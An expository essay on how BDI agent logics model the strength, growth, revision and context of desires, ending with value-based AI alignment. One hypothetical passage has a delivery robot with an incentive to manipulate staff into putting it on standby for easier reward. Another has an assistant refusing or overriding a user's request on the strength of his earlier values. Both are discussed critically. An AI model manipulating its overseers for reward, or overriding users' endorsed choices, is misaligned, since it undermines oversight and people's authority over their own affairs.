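Suppose María would pay $800 for a mountain place and $600 for rafting. The mountain trip costs $500, the rafting trip costs $200, and each has a 90 per cent chance of giving her what she wants. Multiplying that chance by what she would pay minus the cost gives 0.9 × (800 − 500) = 270 for the mountain trip and 0.9 × (600 − 200) = 360 for the rafting trip. Her agent therefore forms a stronger intention to book the rafting, although she still desires a mountain place more.

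A few days later María breaks her ankle and rejects climbing completely, with a degree of 1. Her agent's response depends on which consistency rule she has chosen. A lenient rule lets her like and reject the same thing, so the agent stores both numbers. A stricter rule requires the degrees of liking and rejection for any outcome to total at most 1, and the strictest forbids her to like anything she rejects even slightly. Under either stricter rule her desires are now inconsistent, and Casali and colleagues suggest that the agent could delete her desire to climb.

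That doesn't seem to be enough. In their logic, liking a mountain place to 0.8 means liking every holiday at a mountain place to at least 0.8, including one where she climbs. María's wishes broke the strict rules even before the accident, because the distant mountain place scores 0.8 and 0.7, a total of 1.5. She would have to restrict each wish, for instance to a nearby mountain place without climbing. Casali and colleagues leave a general method for revising desires to future work.

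### Coffee or tea

Dubois and colleagues use the same rule for "or". They give every possible situation a number for how satisfactory it would be, and define the strength of a desire by its worst case:

```
strength(p)  =  the lowest satisfaction in any situation
                where p is true
```

If the desire for coffee has strength 0.9 and the desire for tea 0.4, then the desire for "coffee or tea" has strength 0.4, because the agent might be served tea. An agent that strongly desires "coffee or tea" must therefore be pleased with either.

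The usual BDI logics, by contrast, imply that a woman who wants her tooth filled also wants it to be "filled or pulled". Under the worst-case rule, her desire for "filled or pulled" is only as strong as her desire to have the tooth pulled, which may be zero. *The Strength of Desires* says that, in general, fewer situations remain possible as an agent's beliefs accumulate, but more situations count as satisfactory as its desires accumulate.

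The rule is less plausible for "and". Under it, if Paul likes cheese and likes wine, he must like having both at least as much as either one. Dubois and colleagues note that this fails if the wine is corked. In *Nonmonotonic desires*, Dubois, Lorini and Prade make a first attempt at modelling cases where two things together are less satisfying than either alone, as with the woman who would like a dog and would like a cat, but doesn't want both.

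The logic also rules out conflicting desires. Dubois and colleagues assume that at least one situation has a satisfaction of zero, since otherwise the agent would desire everything. The smoker either smokes or doesn't in that situation, so one of his two desires must have strength zero. The basic version of María's logic, however, can represent his conflict.

### Desires that grow while they wait

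In these two logics, a desire keeps its strength until someone changes it. People's desires often grow when they go unsatisfied, as hunger does. Rens and Meyer (2015), in *Hybrid POMDP-BDI*, introduced a rule for this. Their agent combines BDI goals with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard way of planning when actions may fail and sensors may be wrong. After each action, it updates the level of every desire:

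```
new level  =  old level + 1 − satisfaction
```

Satisfaction runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the agent's present state meets the goal. If the agent isn't sure what state it is in, it averages satisfaction over the possible states, weighted by their probability.

Suppose a rover has one goal of keeping its battery charged and another of collecting soil samples:

| Goal | Old level | Satisfaction | Increase | New level |
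|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charging | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Sampling | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

Sampling now has the higher level, but the rover doesn't switch to it immediately. In this first version, the agent has one intention at a time and uses a test called Refocus to determine when it may choose a new one. The test is based on the last few satisfaction readings for the current intention. The agent keeps its current intention until it has enough readings, and then chooses again only if satisfaction has been rising by less than a set amount per step.

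Suppose the test uses five readings and a threshold of 0.05, and the current intention is charging. If the satisfaction of charging has gone 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, the average rise is 0.1, so the rover keeps charging even though sampling has the higher level. If the next three readings are all 0.9, the last five are 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, and the average rise falls to 0.025, so the rover may choose again. If the satisfaction of sampling has stayed at 0.2, its level is now 4.7 and that of charging is 2.4, so the rover leaves to collect samples.

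Unlike in the basic control loop, a desire that isn't acted on can grow stronger over time, because its new strength is calculated partly from its previous strength. If it goes without action long enough, it will eventually become the strongest desire.

The rule works less well when a goal is temporarily impossible. If the rover's drill jams, sampling makes no progress and Refocus lets the rover choose again. But sampling's level has risen by 0.8 at every step, so it may well still be the highest, and the rover may choose sampling again. Rens and Moodley acknowledge that a poorly satisfied goal will be "a top contender" the next time the agent chooses.

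They also admit that the levels never go down, which "does not reflect reality". They argue that only the differences between levels matter, so a satisfied desire falls behind as the others rise. But this can take a long time. Suppose sampling has reached 50 after a long wait and the rover then satisfies it completely, while charging has a level of 10 and a satisfaction of 0.5. Charging gains 0.5 per step, so it needs 80 steps to catch up. Until then, sampling remains the rover's strongest desire, even though it is already satisfied.

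### Weights and frozen intentions

Rens and Moodley later extended the design so that an agent can pursue several intentions at once. They found in experiments that goals which were already intentions kept gaining strength, so others never got a turn. Their new rule therefore stops the level of an intention from rising, and it multiplies every other increase by a weight for how important the goal is:

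```
if g is an intention:   new level  =  old level
otherwise:              new level  =  old level
                                      + weight × (1 − satisfaction)
```

The weights of all the goals add up to 1. If the rover starts as before, with a weight of 0.7 for charging and 0.3 for sampling, and charging is its intention, the update gives:

| Goal | Old level | Weight | Increase | New level |
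|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charging | 2.00 | 0.7 | 0 (intention) | 2.00 |
| Sampling | 1.50 | 0.3 | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 1.74 |

Charging is still ahead. If nothing else changes, sampling reaches 1.98 at the next update and overtakes charging at the one after, when it reaches 2.22. The rover can then add sampling to its intentions if the designer has listed the two goals as compatible. If they are incompatible and charging is its only intention, the rover switches when charging stops making enough progress.

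The level determines which goals become intentions, but not how much effort each one gets. When the agent plans, it scores a course of action by how well it satisfies the current intentions, multiplied by their weights, minus the costs. The levels don't appear in this calculation. Rens and Moodley describe someone whose wish for a snack has grown during a film and now biases their actions towards eating, but under the planning formula a long wait wouldn't have that effect.

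### What the simulations found

Rens and Moodley tested the extended design in two simulated settings, with ten trials for each combination of weights. In one, an agent on a six-by-six grid had to visit the four corners and collect twelve scattered items. Each trial lasted 100 actions, and most kinds of action went wrong 5 per cent of the time. These are the averages for three of the seven combinations:

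| Weights | Corner visits | Items collected |
|---|---|---|
| All on collecting | 0.3 to 0.5 per corner | 11 |
| Half on collecting, half on one corner | 4.6 to that corner | 3.5 |
| A fifth on each of the five goals | 2.2 to 2.5 per corner | 0.6 |

Rens and Moodley conclude that the agent pursues each goal with a dedication proportional to the goal's weight. This is roughly true of the corners, which got about equal attention when they had equal weights. Collecting, however, fell more than proportionally. With half the weight, the agent collected about a third as many items, and with a fifth of the weight, about a twentieth as many.

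In the other setting, the agent managed three rechargeable batteries. A battery lost one volt per time step while it was in the pack and gained one while it was out. The agent had two goals: to keep the pack's total voltage between 3 and 9, and to keep batteries charging. The voltage was in range 65.8 per cent of the time when the agent could pursue both goals at once, with equal weights, and 53.6 per cent of the time when it had to pursue one goal at a time.

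Raising the weight on voltage from 0.5 to 0.8 made the result worse, at 56.6 per cent when the agent could pursue both goals. One likely reason is that the agent neglected charging and then had too few charged batteries to put in the pack. Giving a goal more weight therefore doesn't always help the agent achieve it.

These experiments show that the design works and that the weights affect what the agent does, but none of them compares the agent with one whose desires have fixed strengths, so how much the changing levels contribute is unknown. Rens and Moodley also leave open when it is better to freeze the levels of intentions and when to let them rise.

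### When a new belief changes a desire

The level of the rover's desire changes because the rover has gone without something, but what it would find satisfactory stays the same. New information can change an intention without changing the desire behind it. In an example from Dubois and colleagues, a woman who likes sushi plans to eat some at a certain restaurant, then learns that the fish may not be fresh. She orders something else, but she likes sushi as much as before.

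In other cases, a belief creates a new desire and gives it a strength. *A logical model of Theory of Mind for virtual agents* (2014), which describes characters for practising job interviews, has a rule of this kind:

```
If    the agent desires p with strength k,
and   it strongly believes that q will lead to p,
and   q doesn't conflict with its other desires,
then  it desires q with strength k.
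```

If a candidate wants a job and strongly believes that staying calm will get it, she comes to want to stay calm as much as she wants the job. This rule doesn't apply if she also strongly believes that staying calm would lead to something she doesn't want. If she believes only moderately that it would, she may still adopt the desire to stay calm.

Wassel and Thomason's metarule also passes on a desire's full priority, but only to what an action requires. Staying calm isn't required for getting a job, so it seems odd for the desire to stay calm to be as strong as the desire for the job. The belief that calmness will help only has to exceed a fixed threshold, so a candidate who is nearly certain of it wants to stay calm no more than one whose belief barely passes. If strength were expected value, the desire for a less certain means would be weaker.

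### Revising the desire itself

An agent can also change what it finds satisfactory. Dubois and colleagues call this desire revision and model it on belief revision, in which an agent that accepts a new belief gives up whatever contradicts it. In desire revision, the agent must avoid wanting everything. It therefore adds the new desire and checks how satisfying the worst remaining situation is. If that level is above zero, the agent wants everything to at least that degree, so it drops every old desire that is no stronger.

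Suppose a man wants to smoke with strength 0.8 and to swim with strength 0.5. He then comes to want not to smoke, with strength 1. He would now be satisfied to at least 0.8 whether he smoked or not, so he drops all old desires of 0.8 or less. This removes the desire to smoke, as it should, but also the desire to swim, which has nothing to do with smoking. If swimming had been at 0.8 and smoking at 0.5, he would have kept the desire to swim. It is hard to see why keeping that desire should depend on how strongly he had wanted to smoke.

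Lorini (2021), in *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change*, does without numbers and ranks situations from least to most desirable. An agent desires something if it is false in all of the lowest-ranked situations. It strongly desires something if every situation where it is true ranks above every situation where it is false. There are two ways to revise the ranking:

```
Radical revision by p:       put every situation where p is true
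                             above every one where p is false.
Conservative revision by p:  take the lowest-ranked situations
                             where p is false, and put them
                             below everything else.
```

Otherwise the old order stays the same. Lorini illustrates radical revision with two self-driving vehicles at a crossroads. The first strongly desires not to lose time and not to collide. When it learns that the second is an ambulance carrying a patient, it comes to want the ambulance to lose no time.

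Four situations are enough to compare the two rules. The car can go first while the ambulance waits, it can let the ambulance pass, both can wait, or they can collide. The ambulance loses no time only if the car lets it pass. Suppose that if the car has to wait, it is at first indifferent to whether the other vehicle waits too:

```
Before:        go first > let it pass = both wait > collide
Radical:       let it pass > go first > both wait > collide
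Conservative:  go first > let it pass = both wait > collide
```

After radical revision, the car most desires to let the ambulance pass. It still desires not to lose time, but no longer strongly, because it waits in the situation it most prefers.

Conservative revision changes nothing, because the lowest-ranked situation in which the ambulance loses time is the collision, which is already at the bottom. Letting the ambulance pass was never among the worst situations, so by Lorini's definition the car already desired that the ambulance lose no time, though it desired to go first more strongly.

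The conservative rule does have an effect on a car that cares only about its own time and so ranks waiting no higher than colliding:

```
Before:        go first > let it pass = both wait = collide
Conservative:  go first > let it pass > both wait = collide
```

This car acquires a desire to let the ambulance pass, but it would still rather go first.

Conservative revision therefore seems too weak for the ambulance, but radical revision can be too strong. Suppose that in a fifth situation the car gets out of the way by driving into a bus queue. The ambulance loses no time, so radical revision ranks this situation above one in which the ambulance waits a few seconds.

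The logic of Dubois and colleagues represents the strength of a desire as a number, so a new desire can come in at any strength. Suppose the car gives 0.9 to going first, 0.3 to letting the ambulance pass, 0.3 to both vehicles waiting and 0 to a collision. If the new desire to let the ambulance pass has strength 0.6, the value for that outcome rises to 0.6 and the car still prefers to go first. If the new desire has strength 1, the car prefers to let the ambulance pass. Someone still has to decide how strong the new desire should be.

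### Whether the car changed its mind

Lorini keeps the ranking of situations by desirability separate from a ranking by plausibility, which represents the agent's beliefs. So does *A Dynamic Preference Logic for reasoning about Agent Programming* (2019). Lorini assumes that the two rankings don't affect each other, to exclude wishful thinking. But this also means that learning about the ambulance changes only the car's beliefs. Changing its desires is a separate operation, and no rule in the logic determines when a change in belief should lead to a change in desire.

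One could also describe the same case as a change of belief alone, in which the car always wanted ambulances to get through and has only now learned that this vehicle is one. The car lets the vehicle pass under either description, but its later behavior would differ if it then found out that the vehicle is an ordinary van. A car that had only changed its beliefs would go back to wanting to go first. After a radical revision, the new ranking stays until something revises it again, so the car would keep giving way to the van.

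### What the designer sets by hand

The designer of Rens and Moodley's agent chooses the goals, their weights, the costs of actions and which goals are compatible. The designer also writes a formula for how well each state satisfies each goal, and decides how many readings the progress test uses and how slow progress must be before the agent gives up. Rens and Moodley expect that finding a good threshold will take some experimentation.

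María has to enter her likes and dislikes, and her agent's programmer decides how to convert them into money. Lorini's car needs an initial ranking and an instruction to revise it. Dubois and colleagues say the designer of an artificial agent should specify what activates its desires. Their example is a robot carer that wants to give an old person medicine every day at 4 pm.

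## How context changes which desires count

Context can determine whether an agent has a desire at all. The robot carer, for example, wants to give the medicine only when it is 4 pm. Circumstances can also change how much a desire weighs against the agent's other motives, and whether the agent endorses it, that is, accepts it as a desire to act on. A man in hospital with a broken leg might endorse his desire for morphine. A year later, he might want it just as much but wish he didn't.

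If he turns down a dose, his behaviour alone doesn't show why. He may not want it, he may want something else more, or he may refuse to treat the craving as a reason for anything.

### Conditional desires

Wassel and Thomason mention a traveller who doesn't want to be in Chicago if the airports there are closed. This is a conditional desire, one that the agent has given some circumstance. The context condition of a plan affects only how an agent pursues a goal it already has, but this condition determines whether the traveller has the desire. As a default rule, it looks like this:

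```
D: Chicago's airports are closed -> not in Chicago
```

It is tempting to write it instead as an ordinary desire that a conditional statement be true:

```
Desire(if Chicago's airports are closed, then not in Chicago)
```

These are different desires. In standard logic, an "if-then" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so open airports satisfy the second desire wherever the traveller is. Someone with that desire has a reason to help clear snow from the runways. Someone who follows the default rule has no such reason, because when the airports reopen, the rule stops applying and there is no longer a desire to satisfy.

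The default rule and the desired conditional also give different results when the traveller learns something new. If she learns that the airports have closed, the default rule applies and she wants to be elsewhere. With the desired conditional, axiom K gives that result only if she *wants* the airports to be closed. The variant of K that works with beliefs gives the right result, but it also implies that the dentist's patient wants her pain.

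A more serious problem is that wanting the airports open creates spurious desires. If the airports are open in all of the traveller's desire worlds, then "if the airports are closed, I am in Chicago" is trivially true in all of them. She therefore counts as wanting this conditional to be true, although she only wanted to catch her flight.

One way to avoid the problem is to compare only the situations in which the condition holds. Suppose the traveller ranks the possibilities like this:

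```
open, in Chicago  >  open, elsewhere  >
closed, elsewhere  >  closed, in Chicago
```

Of the two situations with closed airports, the traveller prefers the one where she is not in Chicago, so that is what she wants if they close. Like a default rule, this comparison allows for exceptions. If her daughter were in hospital in Chicago, the best situation with closed airports might be one where the traveller is there too. Dignum and colleagues define conditional obligations and norms in a similar way, but their operator for desires takes no condition.

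Lorini uses "conditional desire" differently, to mean what an agent would want if it came to *want* some other thing. A woman who would want a warm coat if she came to want to live in Chicago has a conditional desire in this sense. The condition is a change in her desires, so the definition doesn't cover what she would want if the airports closed.

### A desire operator for each context

Another approach is to keep desires unconditional but give the agent a separate desire operator for each context. A researcher might have these:

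```
Desire_office(finish the paper)
Desire_home(spend time with family)
```

Each context's operator has its own set of desire worlds and can satisfy the usual axioms, so her desires can conflict between home and the office but not within either. Axiom K combines desires only within a context, so it no longer implies that she wants to type at the dinner table.

An index can stand for a person instead of a place. Dignum and colleagues index each obligation by the person the agent owes it to. An agent can owe Bill one thing and Chris the opposite, but it can't owe Bill both.

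The method works best when contexts are clearly separate. If a smoker wants a cigarette and at the same moment wants not to have one, the method needs two contexts for one situation. A designer could call them "craving" and "health", but then the contexts are just names for the smoker's motives, and any conflict could be removed by adding another label. The operators also don't determine what the smoker does, or which desires apply when the office phones the researcher during dinner.

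To choose across contexts, an agent needs some way to compare them, and this can give it a motive to change its context. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses an artificial agent whose reward depends on both its situation and its current context, such as an instruction from a user. If the agent maximises its total reward over time, it has an incentive to enter contexts where reward is easy to get. Suppose the delivery robot gets one point a minute in delivery mode and three in standby mode. It would earn 180 points in an hour on standby and only 60 in an hour of deliveries, so it has a reason to persuade the staff to put it on standby.

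Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an agent whose desires depend on context compare two courses of events only if both contain the same contexts at the same times. A delivery agent, for example, would prefer a good hour of deliveries to a bad one but have no preference between deliveries and standby. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to engineer this at scale.

### Three sellers and one budget

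Context affects the weight of a desire partly through the other motives that compete with it. Dignum and colleagues designed the B-DOING architecture to handle this competition. Its name stands for beliefs, desires, obligations, intentions, norms and goals. An obligation is something the agent owes another agent, often because of a promise or an order, and there is usually a penalty for breaking it. A norm is a more stable rule of a whole group. One process weighs desires, obligations and norms to decide which goals to adopt, keep or drop, and another turns goals into intentions.

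Their main example is a software agent that has to buy a book as cheaply as possible. It finds the book on Amazon for $40, bids $35 in an eBay auction, and promises to buy through a broker called El Cheapo if the broker finds a copy for less than $30. Then the user says that the book has to arrive by Monday, so the agent orders it from Amazon. Immediately afterwards, it wins the auction, and El Cheapo reports a copy for $28.

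The agent now owes $103 for three copies of one book, and the user can spend only $50. Even the two cheapest copies together would cost $63, so the agent can pay only one seller. Cancelling the Amazon order costs $10. Not paying the eBay seller damages the user's public reputation, and backing out of the deal with El Cheapo causes some hassle.

| If the agent pays only | Total cost | Other consequences |
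|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $40 | Damaged reputation, hassle |
| eBay | $35 + $10 = $45 | Hassle |
| El Cheapo | $28 + $10 = $38 | Damaged reputation |

Each source of motivation favours a different seller. Dignum and colleagues judge that the penalties for broken obligations make Amazon the best choice. The norms favour eBay, because public commitments take priority when commitments conflict. The desire to save money favours El Cheapo, even with the cancellation fee.

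The obligation to Amazon may outweigh the desire to save money if the user doesn't expect to deal with eBay or El Cheapo again. But if the user often buys on eBay and Amazon will waive its fee, eBay may be the better choice.

### Whether Arrow's theorem applies to motives

Dignum and colleagues would like a general method for combining the three rankings, but they argue that the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining voters' preferences rules one out. To see the difficulty that the theorem generalises, suppose the sources rank the sellers as follows. The first choices come from the example, and the order for desires follows from the costs. The other places are plausible guesses.

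| Source | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desires | El Cheapo | Amazon | eBay |
| Obligations | Amazon | eBay | El Cheapo |
| Norms | eBay | El Cheapo | Amazon |

If the sources vote on each pair of sellers, El Cheapo beats Amazon two to one, Amazon beats eBay two to one, and eBay beats El Cheapo two to one. The results form a cycle, so no seller beats both of the others.

Arrow proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, when there are more than two options, no method of combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

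```
Any rankings:  it works whatever the separate rankings are
Ordering:      it ranks all the options, without cycles
Unanimity:     if every source prefers x to y, so does the result
Independence:  whether x ranks above y in the result depends only
               on how each source ranks x against y
No dictator:   no source's preferences always prevail
```

Dignum and colleagues state the independence condition too weakly. In their version, only the separate rankings may influence the result. A points system satisfies this and the other conditions if each source ranks every option. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, every seller gets six points, and the resulting tie is a permissible ranking.

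The actual condition rules out the points system. Suppose the norms now rank Amazon above El Cheapo and still rank eBay first. Amazon then has seven points and eBay six, so Amazon ranks above eBay, even though no source has changed its ranking of those two.

Even when correctly stated, the theorem limits a single agent only if its conditions are reasonable for motives. Doyle and Wellman asked a similar question about combining default rules in *Impediments to Universal Default Theories* (1991), and some of their answers are useful here.

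The philosopher Susan Hurley challenged the requirement that a method handle every possible set of rankings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued that a moral criterion, unlike a voter, can rank a given set of options in only one way and so can't "change its mind". A method for weighing moral reasons therefore needn't handle every possible set. This seems right for a norm that public commitments come first, but it is less convincing for desires. Once the user needs the book by Monday, fast delivery may matter more than saving $2, and the ranking of the same three purchases may change.

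Unanimity is hard to dispute, because if all three sources ranked Amazon above eBay, the agent would have no reason to prefer eBay. Independence is more debatable. Doyle and Wellman point out that methods that violate it reward voters for misrepresenting their preferences, as when Br'er Rabbit pretends to dread the briar patch. Norms and penalties can't misrepresent preferences, so this isn't a reason to impose independence on motives. Still, it is odd for the choice between Amazon and eBay to depend on how the sources rank El Cheapo.

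The ban on dictators loses most of its moral force within a single agent. A dictator wrongs the other voters, but nobody is wronged if an agent's obligations always prevail over its desires. Doyle and Wellman likewise find the ethical case for the ban "less obvious" for reasoning than for politics.

An agent may not need a complete ranking either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people sometimes neither prefer one option to another nor regard the two as equally good, and that this needn't be irrational. The book agent could rank one seller above another only when no source disagreed. It would then leave all three sellers unranked, and could pay any of them. But it must still choose one. Doyle and Wellman's donkey will starve if it refuses to choose between nearby hay and more distant apples.

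The most doubtful assumption, which the list leaves out, is that the inputs can only be rankings. Arrow made it because he thought it made no sense to compare the strength of one person's preferences with another's. Such comparisons are much more plausible within one agent. Someone can reasonably think, for example, that saving $2 isn't worth a damaged reputation. Dignum and colleagues' logic already gives each outcome a value for its social benefit and another for the punishment it would bring, but uses these values only to rank outcomes.

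Even rough grades may be enough. If each source graded every seller excellent, good, acceptable or poor, the agent could rank the sellers by their median grade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that this method satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once they are adapted to grades. But the grades must mean the same thing for every source, so a designer has to decide how much money matters as much as a kept promise. Arrow's theorem gives a designer a reason to collect more than rankings, but it doesn't show that an agent's motives can't be combined.

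### Three ways to choose a seller

Dignum and colleagues compare three methods. The simplest is a fixed ranking of the sources, like those that define the BOID agent types. A "dutiful" agent puts obligations first and pays Amazon, a "social" agent puts norms first and pays eBay, and a "hedonistic" agent puts desires first and pays El Cheapo. This method gives an answer whenever the top-ranked source has a single favourite, but it doesn't account for how much the agent stands to gain or lose. If Amazon's penalties still counted as the worst, the dutiful agent would pay Amazon $40 even if El Cheapo had found the book for $1.

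A common scale takes the stakes into account. Let *r* be what the user would pay to avoid a damaged reputation, and *h* what the user would pay to avoid the hassle with El Cheapo. The full costs are:

```
Amazon:     40 + r + h
eBay:       45 + h
El Cheapo:  38 + r
```

If *r* is $20 and *h* is $2, these come to $62, $47 and $58, so the agent should pay eBay. If the user will never use eBay again and *r* is only $1, they come to $43, $47 and $39, so the agent should choose El Cheapo.

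An agent that adds up all the costs will never choose Amazon, because El Cheapo always costs at least $2 less. So an obligation that comes first when the agent considers only penalties may have no effect on this choice. A designer who thinks breaking an agreement with Amazon is bad in itself, apart from the $10 fee, has to add a further cost for that.

Dignum and colleagues object that a common scale gives each source the same weight in every situation. They note that $10 matters less to someone with a higher income, and that an obligation matters more if it is to someone the agent knows and trusts. This is a good objection to fixed weights, but a common scale doesn't require them. The value of *r* has already changed with the user's plans. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe AI systems that could work similarly, with a separate model of each value and weights that depend on context. The designer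 or the training data would still have to determine how the weights change.

As an alternative, Dignum and colleagues suggest choosing whatever at least two of the three sources (desires, obligations and norms) prefer. They defend the rule case by case. For instance, when obligations and norms both oppose the agent's desires, the agent should comply, because other agents might otherwise impose sanctions that interfere with its later goals. With only two options and a definite preference from each source, the rule always gives an answer, but it can be a poor one because two slight preferences outweigh a very strong one.

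The rule gives no answer in the book example, because each of the three sources ranks a different seller first. Dignum and colleagues are inconsistent about this. They first write that their reasoning for cases where desires and norms agree would lead the agent to pay eBay, but the desires rank El Cheapo first. They then acknowledge that the rule fails when all three sources disagree. Their simple fallback is to take the top choice under the obligations first, so the fixed ranking still determines the outcome and the agent pays Amazon.

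In the end, the agent avoids the choice. It persuades Amazon to waive the fee, then discovers that the eBay seller misdescribed the book, so it can cancel the bid. It orders through El Cheapo for $28 and breaks no commitments. None of the three methods would have found this solution, because they all take the options and their consequences as given.

### The unwilling addict

If the man who wanted morphine has become addicted, his problem may be that he doesn't endorse his craving, rather than how strong it is. The blog post *Dimensions of Desire* treats a person's endorsement of a desire on reflection as separate from the desire's strength. Desires that people don't endorse can keep them from pursuing the ends they think best.

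The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave a well-known account of endorsement in his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. A first-order desire is a desire for something such as a drug, while a second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. Frankfurt was most interested in second-order volitions, his term for cases in which a person wants a particular desire to move them to act.

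Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants to take a drug and also wants not to take it. He wants the second desire to determine what he does, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. When he gives in to the craving, he acts on a desire that he doesn't want to act on. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton" addict, who may have the same two first-order desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. Both men may take the drug, but only the unwilling addict acts against a second-order volition when he does.

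Wanting to have a desire isn't the same as wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving so that he can understand them better, but who has no wish to take the drug. With the BDI operators, one could write:

```
The craving:                       Desire(drug)
The wish to abstain:               Desire(not drug)
Wanting to be rid of the craving:  Desire(not Desire(drug))
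Wanting the craving not to win:    Desire(not Intend(drug))
```

The last line comes closest to the unwilling addict's volition. The doctor also wants the craving not to determine what he does, but he has Desire(Desire(drug)) in place of the third line.

### Whether nested desires capture rejection

Putting one desire operator inside another may not adequately represent a person rejecting a desire they still have. Dignum and colleagues leave nested operators to future work. Lorini's logic allows them, but it counts an agent as desiring whatever is false in all of the lowest-ranked situations, which has an odd result. If a man desires the drug, he desires it in every situation he considers. "I don't desire the drug" is therefore false in all of them, including the lowest-ranked, so he counts as desiring not to desire the drug. The same goes for anyone who desires anything, including an addict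 who is happy with his habit.

A better definition could avoid this, but having a nested desire still isn't the same as rejecting a desire. A patient who has to fast before an operation may want not to want food, because hunger is unpleasant. But she doesn't think hunger is a bad reason to eat, and she will eat as soon as the doctors let her.

A person can also reject a second-order desire. Suppose a man wants not to want rest because his parents taught him that rest is lazy. He later decides they were wrong and rejects this second-order desire. A third-order desire could represent that rejection, but he might reject it too, so being higher-order doesn't by itself give a desire more authority. Frankfurt answered that a person can end the series by identifying decisively with one of their desires.

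Endorsement therefore looks more like a decision than a further desire. *Dimensions of Desire* quotes the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who held that adopting an end is "quite a distinct psychical phenomenon from desire" and belongs with acts of will. In BDI terms, the addict might intend never to count his craving as a reason to take the drug, and that intention could persist even on days when he fails to carry it out.

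Suppose the craving has strength 8, the wish to abstain has strength 6, and the second-order desire adds 3 to the wish to abstain. The man abstains, by 9 to 8. If the craving rises to 10, he takes the drug, and the program treats him like someone who had no second-order desire and whose wish to abstain had strength 9. To represent his rejection of the craving, the program has to exclude it when working out what he *should* do but include it when predicting what he *will* do. He can then plan around the craving, for instance by avoiding the street where his dealer lives.

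When he avoids that street, he is choosing between contexts because of the desires he would have in them. The agent that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose would have no reason to do this, because it has no preferences between contexts. Their proposal prevents a robot from manoeuvring into standby mode, but it would also prevent this kind of self-control.

### Preferences built from values

The second-order account doesn't explain why the man endorsed his desire for morphine in hospital and rejects it now. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They argue that people construct preferences from values, norms and other reasons. A preference only ranks one option above another, while a value such as honesty, health or beauty also carries information about what makes an option good, which helps to predict what a person would approve of in a new situation.

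They suggest modelling human decisions in three stages:

```
Evaluate:      judge the options separately by each value
Commensurate:  weigh these judgements against one another
               in the present context, where possible
Decide:        choose using the resulting preferences,
               which may leave some options unranked
```

In hospital, the man judges morphine by how well it relieves his pain, and it works very well. A year later, his leg has healed, and the drug now threatens his health and makes him less reliable as a father. His values therefore support the craving much less, however strong it is. On this view, he rejects the craving because of those values and doesn't need a separate desire about it.

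This also gives a computer program more information about what the man wants. A program that inferred his preferences only from his choices might conclude that he prefers the drug, because he keeps taking it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise this kind of inference in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, which builds on their critique, reviewed 94 papers from the field and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute.

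But values don't fully replace an account of endorsement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count some desires among a person's reasons, including the desire to avoid pain. Withdrawal is painful, so the addict still has a reason to satisfy the craving, and nothing in the model determines how much weight to give it. The man whose parents taught him to despise rest has a similar problem, because diligence may be one of his values and he now thinks he has too much of it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend combining machine learning with formal theories of argument, which determine which claims survive the objections to them. They propose this as a research programme and haven't built such a system.

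The difference between preferences and values also affects how an AI assistant should treat a request. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant should recognise that a person's values can take priority over what they ask for at the moment. If the addict had told his assistant to help him stay clean, it might refuse to order the drug when he asked for it that night. But if the same request came from a dying man who had decided that comfort now mattered more to him than a clear head, an assistant that relied on his old values would override a choice he fully endorsed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want assistants to remain uncertain about people's values and to let those values change, so this assistant would have to find out what had changed before it refused.
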